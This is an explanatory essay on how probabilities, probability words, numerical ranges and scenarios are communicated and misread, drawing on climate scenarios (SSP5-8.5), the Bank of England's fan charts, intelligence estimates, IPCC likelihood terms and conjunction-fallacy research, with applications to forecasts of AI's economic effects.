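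Separating what a decision-maker controls from what they don't resolves much of the dispute. For a farmer, rainfall is a *state of the world* that can only be estimated, while irrigation is a *choice*. The farmer needs to compare the harvests with and without irrigation, each averaged over wet and dry years. Putting a 60% probability on irrigating and averaging the two harvests would not help the farmer choose.

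Grübler and Nakicenovic are therefore right about a reader who controls the outcome. A world government choosing between two emissions paths would learn nothing from the probability that it will choose the first. But there is no world government, and each body must take the choices of others as given. Engineers planning a sea wall for a small coastal town can't change global emissions, so knowing the probability of each emissions path would help them decide how high to build.

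The same distinction applies to AI. The Italian finance ministry has little influence over how fast American companies improve their models, so it can reasonably assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The US government can subsidise or restrict those companies, so it needs a separate forecast for each of its policy options, with probabilities only for what it doesn't control, such as whether a technical approach will stop working. The UK scenarios for 2030 are consistent with this distinction because they leave out any action by the British government.

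An outcome can depend on people's choices and still be predictable to others. Insurers, for example, forecast the number of careless drivers every year. Prediction is harder when people may read the forecast and change what they do. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, judged such behaviour largely unpredictable.

Publishing a probability can change the outcome it forecasts. Suppose the chance of a sharp rise in unemployment is 40% if the government does nothing. For every 10 percentage points in the forecast that economists publish, the government does enough to cut the real chance by 5 points. If they publish 40%, the real chance falls to 20% and the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that would match the real chance after publication is about 27%, since 40 − 27 ÷ 2 is about 27. Economists would have to publish 27% even though they believed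 the chance was 40% without government action.

Sometimes any single probability would be wrong once published, because the government's response depends on it. Suppose the forecast outcome has a 40% chance of happening, and the government ignores any forecast up to 30% but above that pays for a retraining programme that cuts the chance to 10%. If economists publish 40%, the programme goes ahead and the chance becomes 10%. If they publish 10%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 40%. Two conditional forecasts, 40% without the programme and 10% with it, are right whatever the government does. They also show the government how much the programme would reduce the chance, which a single figure can't.

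Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Optimistic forecasts of AGI may similarly attract money and talent that speed up its arrival. The probability of rapid progress would then depend partly on earlier forecasts, and outside forecasters would have to guess how investors will react to the next one.

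### The dispute over SSP5-8.5

Climate scientists' highest emissions scenario offers a long test of both arguments. They published its first version, RCP8.5, in 2011. The name refers to a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, a measure of the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches about the same level and was the highest of the IPCC's main projections in 2021.

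RCP8.5 was at roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy that researchers had published when it was developed. That doesn't mean it had a 10% probability, because researchers hadn't designed those scenarios to be equally likely. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) quotes Detlef van Vuuren, who led much of the work, as saying that RCP8.5 had always been a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

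Many readers misunderstood RCP8.5. Some research papers called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. Gavin Schmidt, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that consultants and banks had used such projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate impacts had often assumed that specific pathways were the most likely. Schneider's second step holds up well here, because scientists published a scenario without odds and readers assumed odds that were much too high.

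The IPCC eventually wrote in its 2021 report that the likelihood of such scenarios "is considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector". "Low" is not a term on the panel's likelihood scale, so it has no percentage attached. The scenario still stayed at the top of the headline projections.

In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024), Sarofim, Smith and colleagues estimated the probability of very high emissions and radiative forcing. They generated 10,000 emissions paths from experts' estimates of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output, and ran each through a simple climate model with about 1,000 different settings. Only three of the paths (0.03%) had higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. But the chance of radiative forcing exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 was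 0.5%, because warming can itself release carbon and methane. The chance rose to about 7% by 2150.

A scenario's probability therefore means little unless its author says exactly what it applies to. "SSP5-8.5 is very unlikely" can refer to a quantity of coal, a level of forcing or a temperature, which have very different probabilities. The 0.03% also rests on three paths, so it is only a rough estimate of the chance of extreme outcomes, which experts find hard to imagine. AI scenarios have the same ambiguity. The chance that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 is different from the chance that the economy grows as fast as a rapid scenario assumes.

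In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that the emission levels in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also dropped the lowest paths, because emissions had not fallen in the 2020s as those paths assumed. According to Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), the new "high" scenario has half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 from 2024 to 2100 and leads to about 3.3°C of warming, with a 5–95% range of 2.6–4.4°C.

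People drew at least three conclusions from the word "implausible":

- **The scientists had been wrong.** On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its own projections were wrong. The IPCC doesn't produce the scenarios and had made no such admission, as McSweeney and colleagues point out. Nor had the developers of RCP8.5 presented it as the likely outcome.
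- **Action had worked.** Chris Smith, one of the paper's authors, said that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that the world had since made it one. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, another co-author, drew the same lesson.
- **It had never been plausible.** Roger Pielke Jr., who writes the newsletter The Honest Broker, argued that no scenario that needs five times the world's proven coal reserves could be plausible by any standard.

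SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do. Hausfather estimates that around 0.7°C of this gap is due to real progress, and that the rest exists because the scenario was never particularly likely.

Smith and Pielke disagree about how probable RCP8.5 was in 2010, and nobody recorded a probability at the time. If the scenario's developers had published one of, say, 5%, a fall to well under 1% would now be measurable. It would also have been harder to excuse calling RCP8.5 "business as usual", and dropping the scenario later would not have looked like an admission of error, because its developers had already said it was unlikely.

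A probability assigned to RCP8.5 in 2011 might have been badly wrong, though. Global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so experts could easily have given the scenario a 20% or 30% chance. Publishing that number under the IPCC's name would have made the misuse worse, as Lempert and colleagues feared. In 2020, when Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters proposed a single set of best-estimate probabilities for emissions scenarios, other researchers similarly warned of false certainty. A published probability needs a date and regular revision. Schmidt complains that updating the pathways now takes about a decade, and thinks annual updates are possible if funders make them a priority.

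Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the new scenarios either. They judge only that all seven are plausible, and warn readers not to treat "medium" as the most likely. But calling one scenario plausible and another implausible is already a judgment about probability, without a number. Someone who needs a single figure will probably take the 2.9°C of the "medium" scenario. Others may think that dropping SSP5-8.5 has ruled out extreme warming. The IAMC, the consortium of modelling groups, cautions in its explainer *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate.

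SSP5-8.5 also has uses for which its probability hardly matters. Schmidt notes that the IPCC wanted to describe a world 4°C warmer, and in practice enough models reached that level only under this scenario. Researchers who estimate how damage rises with each degree also need hot simulations, and a strong warming signal is easier to separate from natural variation. Problems arose when readers treated the same simulations as forecasts.

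### The Bank of England moves the other way

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, advised the Bank of England to stop publishing probabilities after it had done so for nearly three decades. The Bank's *fan charts* showed future inflation as bands of colour that widened with time. The darkest band had a 30% chance of containing the outcome, and all the bands together had a 90% chance. The Bank commissioned Bernanke's review after inflation passed 11% in 2022, far outside the charts of the year before.

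In April 2024 Bernanke recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts and publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. He found that the charts had weak conceptual foundations, gave readers little information that the Bank couldn't convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. The Bank accepted the need for change but moved gradually. Its November 2024 report still had fan charts but also set out three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure would fade: largely on its own, only after a period of weak demand, or more slowly because wage and price setting had changed permanently. In May 2025 the Bank published two worked scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

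This is weak support for the opponents of weights, because the reason to prefer scenarios is specific to central banks. The Bank's main forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, but the Bank's own committee sets the rate. A fan chart is therefore a forecast conditional on the publisher's own choice, and it can't show what the committee would do if inflation went off course. A scenario can show, for example, that rates will have to stay higher if wages keep rising, which helps firms and lenders anticipate decisions.

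The Bank also began using weights again almost at once. It built its main projection in November 2024 on the second of the three cases, and committee members explained their votes by how much weight they put on each. Readers learned that some members worried more about the third case, but not whether those members gave it a 20% chance or a 60% one. The Bank also gets a new inflation outcome every month, which AGI forecasters don't. Over the years, outsiders could count how often inflation fell inside the bands, but they can't check scenarios without probabilities that way.

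### Which uses need weights

| What the reader is doing | Where weights help |
|---|---|
| Dividing money among different dangers | On every scenario, even if they are rough |
| Preparing for what others will do | On the others' decisions |
| Choosing between its own policies | On whatever it doesn't control, and never on its own options |
| Looking for cases in which a plan fails | Nowhere during the search; afterwards, on the cases it finds |
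| Studying how a system behaves under extreme conditions | Nowhere |

Schneider was mostly thinking of the first two tasks and his opponents of the last three, which is partly why neither side persuaded the other. Dessai and Hulme likewise concluded that the value of probabilities depends on the goal, the timescale and who is doing the analysis, and they saw promise in combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. For AI, that would mean forecasting growth or unemployment for each scenario and policy, and listing the scenario weights in a separate column so that readers can replace them with their own.

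How precise the probabilities must be depends on the decision. The median economist gave rapid AI progress a 10% chance in one of Karger and colleagues' two surveys and a 20% chance in the other. If a retraining scheme is worth its cost whenever the chance of rapid progress is above 5%, a finance ministry can go ahead without settling which estimate is right. If the break-even chance is 15%, the scheme is worth its cost under one estimate but not the other, and the ministry has good reason to pay for a better forecast.

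## How readers interpret probability words and numerical ranges

Suppose a finance ministry should fund a retraining scheme only if the chance of rapid AI progress is above 15%. It needs to know a forecaster's estimate to within a few percentage points, but forecasters often give a word, such as "unlikely", or a range. Psychologists have tested how people read both, mostly with statements about climate, weather and health. Readers tend to interpret "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the writers intended. They disagree about which values in a range are most likely, and many take a wide range as a sign that the forecaster knows little.

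### Words among intelligence officers

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planner and his colleagues had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he then asked the other members of the board, who had agreed on the wording without noticing that they interpreted it differently, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

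Kent proposed five fixed terms, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (about 75%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). He wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without a modifier. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted fixed meanings. Their best argument was that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

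Kent relied on an informal poll, but Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a formal survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Wark asked the analysts to give a percentage, in steps of ten, for each of 41 expressions, and gave the policy officers a simplified questionnaire. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers for an expression were within 10 percentage points of the most common one.

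| Expression | Most common answer: analysts | Most common answer: policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will | 100 | 100 | 91% | 91% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80 | 80% | 81% |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Could | 50 | 50 | 60% | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% | 55% |

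Policy officers chose lower figures than analysts mainly for phrases that express high probabilities, such as "highly likely". They chose higher figures than analysts for "serious possibility", although Wark writes that their figures were consistently lower.

The last three rows matter most for AI, where forecasters often use "could" and "possible". Amodei first said that AI "could" push unemployment to 10–20%, then wrote that it "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Wark's analysts would have read this as a jump from about 50% to about 100%, although four in ten of them would have given "could" a different probability. Kent used "possible" to signal that no odds were available, but most of those who answered supplied odds anyway, most commonly 50%. Readers may do the same when a scenario writer calls a future "possible" and declines to say how likely it is.

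*Perception of Probability Words* traces a widely copied chart of probability words, often wrongly credited to Kent, to a study of only 23 NATO officers, which Scott Barclay and colleagues reported in a handbook for the US Defense Department.

### Readers of IPCC sentences

The IPCC's likelihood terms have percentages attached, so researchers can compare what readers understand with an official meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had intended, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. They worked in four groups:

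- The first saw only the sentences.
- The second could also open the IPCC's table of terms and percentages at any time by clicking a button.
- The third saw the IPCC's percentages inside each sentence, next to the term.
- The fourth saw narrower percentages there, spanning only 5 or 10 points.

The button had little effect. Excluding "more likely than not", the share of volunteers' ranges that fell entirely inside the official range rose from 6% in the first group to 14% in the second. Putting numbers in the sentence itself had a larger effect. The next table gives the median best estimates from this study and, from a later and much larger study, the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning.

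| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, 2009: no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, 2009: numbers in the sentence | Estimates matching the IPCC, later study: no numbers | Estimates matching the IPCC, later study: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
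| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

Without numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If finance ministry officials read the words as these volunteers did, and a forecaster called rapid progress "very unlikely", meaning under 10%, the typical official would take it to mean 33% and fund the scheme. Printing the numbers would lower the official's estimate to 17%, but the official would still fund the scheme.

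There are reasons to discount the 2009 figures a little. The researchers made four of the six "unlikely" and "very unlikely" sentences by rewriting positive statements, and three of the four had double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Anyone who lost track of the negatives would give far too high an answer. The double negatives can't fully explain the results, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and two of the three "very unlikely" sentences kept the IPCC's own wording. Assignment to groups was also not fully random, since the first 79 volunteers could only be assigned to the two groups without numbers.

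Press reports can exaggerate how far a typical reader misreads probability words. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives 41% as the public's mean reading of "very unlikely". Because the term means 0–10%, nearly all errors are overestimates, and a few answers of 90% raise the mean much more than the median.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises results from almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. On average, 27% of estimates matched the official meaning when readers had only the words and the IPCC's table, and 40% did when the numbers stood beside the words. Adding the numbers also made readings more similar across languages. This matters when writing for an international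 audience, because *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of Chinese and British readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's and more varied.

About 60% of the estimates missed the official range even when it was printed in the sentence. It is hard to misunderstand "very likely (greater than 90%)", so some of these readers were probably reporting their own view of the claim. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, one of the researchers said that people let their opinions influence their answers. In the 2009 study, though, attitudes to the environment did not consistently predict how people interpreted the terms. If opinions account for part of the gap, better labels will not fully close it, and a forecaster with an unpopular estimate should expect readers to adjust it toward their own views.

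Budescu has also proposed changing the definitions to match everyday usage. He and his colleagues asked people what the words mean to them, drew new boundaries from the American answers, and checked them against Australian and British interpretations of the IPCC sentences. About 40% of those interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Some of that gain is automatic, because the new ranges for the two extreme terms are wider. The wider ranges would also make it harder for the IPCC to distinguish a 92% chance from an 80% one. Printing the numbers gives about the same improvement and loses no precision.

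When the evidence supports a narrower range than the standard one, a forecaster should print the narrower range. In a 2009 study, the ranges volunteers gave fell inside the IPCC's definitions 39% of the time in the group shown narrow percentage ranges and 22% in the group shown the full ranges. Budescu suggests letting authors write, for example, "likely (65–75%)" in such cases.

### What the IPCC's own authors understand

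Writers who use these terms also disagree about what they mean. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment. Of those invited, 346 opened the survey, and many skipped questions. The experts gave the lowest and highest probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence.

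| Phrase | Experts' intervals that lay inside the IPCC's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |

The test was strict, since an expert who answered 60–90% for "likely" counted as wrong. The drop in scores from high to medium confidence is more informative than the low scores themselves. The experts' intervals for statements with "medium confidence" were about 3 percentage points wider on average, and both ends moved towards 50%. Many authors seem to treat lower confidence as a reason to discount the probability, although the IPCC keeps the two scales separate. This is understandable, because its guidance does not clearly define a likelihood term with only medium confidence.

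If AI forecasters publish a probability and rate the evidence behind it as weak, readers may therefore merge the two. Someone who sees "5%, weak evidence" may think the probability is 15% or 20%, and nothing in the survey suggests that a line of explanation would prevent this. People who are more familiar with the scales may interpret them more accurately. 81% of the physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers, and earth scientists gave accurate intervals more often than social scientists did.

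### Severity changes the reading

The same probability word can mean different things for a mild event and a dangerous one. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag gave 152 science students at Boston University one of four versions of a question about either a hurricane that would devastate Boston or early snow flurries. Half the students played a television forecaster who knew that the event had a 10% chance and chose one of the IPCC's terms for it. The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a percentage range.

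The forecasters chose stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, but viewers judged the hurricane less likely, most often putting it at 1–10% and the snow at 10–33%. Patt and Schrag argue that these habits cancel out in ordinary conversation, because speakers exaggerate serious dangers and listeners allow for it. A fixed scale of probability words stops writers from exaggerating, but readers still make the allowance, so they will underestimate the probability of the worst outcomes, where errors cost the most. In Patt and Schrag's illustration, a 10% chance of a $10 million hurricane is an expected loss of $1 million. Readers who halve the probability underestimate that loss by $500,000, while overrating the chance of snow by half adds only $500 to the estimate.

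The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from about 38 students per version, and a hurricane differs from snow flurries in more than severity. Research in medicine has found the opposite effect. According to *Tactful or doubtful?*, listeners who hear that a condition is "possible" judge it more probable when it is more severe, because they suspect the speaker is softening bad news.

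An experiment by Elke Weber and Denis Hilton, which Patt and Schrag describe, shows that an event's severity can raise or lower the probability people read into a phrase. Participants judged what probability a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" for warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. At first they gave lower figures for the more serious conditions, apparently because they assumed that serious illnesses are rarer. Once the researchers told them that all the conditions were equally common, the figures rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening illnesses. The effect of severity is well supported, but its direction depends on how common readers think the event is and on what they think the speaker is trying to do. A forecaster who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" therefore can't predict whether its severity will raise or lower the probability readers infer.

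Context also affects how people interpret numerical probabilities. In another study that Patt and Schrag cite, people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Those who believed the destination was Calcutta described the risk in stronger words than those who believed it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher probability.

### The shape readers see in a range

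When a forecast gives a range such as "1.2–5.5%" without explanation, readers have to decide for themselves how likely the values inside it are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) describes three studies of what people assume. Participants saw unexplained ranges and said whether all values were equally likely, the middle values were more likely, or the extremes were more likely. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that people split fairly evenly between the first two answers, and that a small share chose the third. People who were better with numbers more often said the middle values were more likely. Printing a best estimate inside the range also made that answer more common, and showing a simple graph reduced the disagreement.

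The probabilities a reader infers from a range depend on the distribution they assume. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the typical economist gave 1.2% and 5.5% as the 10th and 90th percentiles of annual growth under rapid AI progress, which implies a 10% chance of growth above 5.5%. A reader who treats these percentiles as hard limits would put that chance at zero. If the reader also treats every value between them as equally likely, they would put the chance of growth above 5% at about 12%, whereas a bell curve fitted to the percentiles gives 16%. These errors are modest in the middle of the distribution, but treating the percentiles as limits removes the tails, which matter most to anyone preparing for an extreme outcome.

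No distribution is correct for the OECD's range of 0.4–1.3 points, because its ends come from scenarios without probabilities. Any distribution that readers see there is their own assumption. A range between scenarios can even have the shape that most people reject, with the middle less likely than the ends. The wheat farmer expects about 4 tonnes a hectare in a dry year and 8 in a wet one. With the spreads and weights used earlier, a harvest near 6 tonnes is about a third as likely as one near 4 and a sixth as likely as one near 8. A reader who assumed that the middle was most likely would pick one of the least likely harvests in the range.

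*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews affected how they thought probability was distributed across an ambiguous numerical range. Being good with numbers did not remove the effect, but making the correct interpretation clear weakened it. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore each find support for their views in an unexplained range for AI's effect on jobs.

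Some readers take the highest number in a range as the correct one. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the real figure might be anywhere between zero and 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest number was correct. According to *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions*, work by Kip Viscusi supports this result, while another team found mixed effects. That review also reports that people perceived the risk as higher when they were given a range than when they were given a single figure. This evidence concerns small health risks, where caution may lead people to focus on the worst number, so it doesn't show that readers of an economic forecast would do the same.

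Readers can mistake two conditional forecasts for a range. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe an example from a record spring flood. In February, the National Weather Service forecast that the river would crest at 47.5 feet with no further rain or snow, or at 49 feet with average amounts. In April, it raised its forecast to 50, then 52, then 54 feet within five days. None of the forecasts included a numerical measure of uncertainty. Wetter weather than average was always possible, but a town that had only the two February figures could easily conclude that 49 feet was the most it had to prepare for.

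### Narrow ranges and the appearance of knowledge

A wider range is more likely to contain the outcome, yet many readers trust it less. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues report five experiments with 923 students and online workers in Britain, Norway and the United States. Participants compared forecasts from teams of climate scientists, such as warming of 1.1–6.4°C from one team and 2.2–5.4°C from another. In the experiments that allowed a neutral or middle answer, participants treated the narrow range as more certain in 45% of responses and the wide range as more certain in 26%.

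Which forecast people choose depends largely on the question. When asked which one "conveys more certainty", most chose the narrow one, which is reasonable because a team that gives a narrow range does sound surer. Their answers were more worrying when the researchers asked which forecast was more certain to be correct. Every temperature between 2.2 and 5.4 is also between 1.1 and 6.4, so the wide forecast can't be wrong unless the narrow one is wrong too. Only about 40% chose the wide one, and about a quarter chose the narrow one. A few may have thought that the team with the narrow range had better models, which is a judgement about the scientists and not the intervals. Telling participants that the wide range reflected differences between countries didn't change their choices.

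In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, who rated how natural, logical and appealing each was. The students preferred the idea that a wide range means uncertainty, but only by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. The preference's consistency across three countries and two languages is decent evidence that it's real, although all the participants came from convenience samples.

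These results mean AI forecasters face pressure to give ranges that are too narrow. People already tend to do this when they estimate quantities, as Løhre and colleagues note, and audiences reward them for it. Participants also rated the team with the narrow range slightly higher for knowledge and competence, but a forecaster can give a narrower range without knowing more. For example, the economists' 1.2–5.5% is an 80% interval. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the matching 50% interval is about 2.2–4.5%. A reader who saw these ranges from two forecasters, without the confidence levels, would probably think the second forecaster knew more, although both had made the same forecast.

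Stating each range's probability largely prevents readers from misjudging which range is more certain. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with 50%. They also suggest printing a narrow and a wide interval together, which would satisfy readers who prefer either kind but make the message more complicated.

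### Error bars, cones, trust and decisions

Readers can also misinterpret a range drawn on a map or chart. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's expected track, sized so that the storm's centre should stay inside it about two times in three. Kenneth Broad and colleagues, who studied Florida's 2004 hurricane season, found that some residents focused on the line down the middle and others assumed the area outside the cone was safe, although the centre can leave the cone and wind and water reach far beyond the centre. Readers may similarly assume that future GDP will stay inside an 80% band on a chart, when it should fall outside the band one time in five.

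Even researchers who publish error bars often misread them. In 2005 Sarah Belia and colleagues asked researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to move two averages, each with error bars, until the difference between them was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 who took part made large errors, and they often failed to distinguish standard error bars from 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as long. An unlabelled bar on a chart of AI's economic effects could show either of these or a range of scenarios.

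In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of a numerical range. This is strong evidence about statements of present fact, such as the unemployment rate, but weaker evidence about forecasts, which have much wider ranges. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* also reports a less reassuring result, that many people blamed the uncertainty in a risk estimate on the experts' self-interest or incompetence. Readers may tolerate a small margin of error in a statistic more readily than a tenfold range in a risk estimate.

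Numerical uncertainty can also help people make decisions. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had participants play the manager of a road maintenance company, choosing each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Participants who saw the probability of freezing made better choices than those who saw only a temperature forecast, and they lost less trust when forecasts turned out wrong. The game suited probabilities particularly well because it had known costs, a clear threshold for action and many rounds in which to learn, all of which a ministry planning for AI in 2030 lacks.

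### Officials and lay readers

Most of these experiments used students, online workers or members of the public, while the readers who act on AI forecasts are mainly officials, executives and their advisers. Some people involved in the IPCC think this difference is decisive. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of its summaries, as saying that the policymakers from 195 countries at the launch understood the terms and that none "raised any serious objection". This is weak evidence, because a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% has no reason to object, just as Kent's board members accepted "serious possibility" while disagreeing about what it meant.

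Studies of professionals mostly agree with the lay studies. Among Wark's policy officers, who read forecasts for a living, 44% put "could" more than 10 points away from the most common answer. The IPCC's own authors often missed its official ranges for probability words. Professionals seem to agree well about ordinary words such as "probably" and "unlikely", but Wark measured only whether they agreed with one another, and people in one office can share a reading that differs from that of the people who supply their forecasts. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* tested six ways of presenting uncertainty and found that participants mostly matched the IPCC's words to roughly the right probabilities, though several still asked for the numbers beside the words.

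The lay results are a poorer guide to how experts and officials read ranges. The more numerate participants in the Dieckmann studies were more likely to see a peak in the middle, so economists would probably agree more than the public does, but on a bell curve, which is the wrong reading of a range between scenarios. *Deliberative Disjunction* (Gregory, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2012) compared experts with lay people on two environmental decisions and found that the groups used numerical ranges and evaluative labels differently. Neither skill with numbers nor concern about the environmental losses explained the difference, so a forecaster can't use officials' numeracy to predict what they will do with a range. A forecaster could test a draft in an afternoon by asking a few of the officials who will use it to each write down the probability they took from it. Kent did much the same in 1951,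 but only after the estimate had gone out.

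## When readers take a scenario for a forecast

Probability words and ranges leave readers to guess at a number, but most scenarios give them only a story. Readers tend to find a story more probable as it gains detail, although each added detail makes it less probable. Two AI scenarios have reached very large audiences since 2025, one about superhuman AI arriving in 2027 and one about an economic collapse in 2028. Both came with warnings about how to read them, yet journalists reported their dates and figures as predictions.

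### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

The chance that locusts arrive and a wheat farmer's harvest falls under 3 tonnes a hectare can't be higher than the chance that the harvest falls under 3 tonnes for any reason, because every year in which both happen is also a year with a harvest under 3 tonnes. By the *conjunction rule*, two things together are never more probable than either one alone.

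Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break the conjunction rule, which says that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, because that option fits the description better.

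A plausible cause can have the same effect as a fitting personality. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance of an event in the following year, and others estimated the chance of both that event and something that might cause it. A group of students answered similar questions.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate, event alone | Average estimate, event with cause |
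|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters: US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters: US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students: a North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of forecasters saw only one version, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Much of the error seems to come from the causal link between the two events. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead asked about the age of a second, unrelated man, 29% made the error.

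The conjunction rule shows that the estimates in each pair are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break may never have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and the story helped by raising a possibility they had missed. The risk of overestimating is greater with a long story, where the reader finds each step convincing and doesn't multiply the probabilities. If an AI scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance.

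How often people make the error depends on how the question is asked. The error rate fell to 56% when students had to choose which statement about Linda to bet on, and to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement separately. Asking for a number of people instead of a probability also reduces it greatly. Some psychologists conclude that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", so they answer a different question. That can't be the whole explanation, since 65% of students who bet real money on rolls of a die, in a task that never mentioned probability, still picked a sequence that could win only if a shorter sequence they could have chosen also won. But the ambiguity matters, because a reader who calls an AI scenario "probable" may mean only that it is coherent.

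### Imagining one future

Picturing an outcome can make readers think it more likely, even without a causal chain leading to it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking students to explain the result as well made no difference, which suggests that the effect depends on how easily an event comes to mind.

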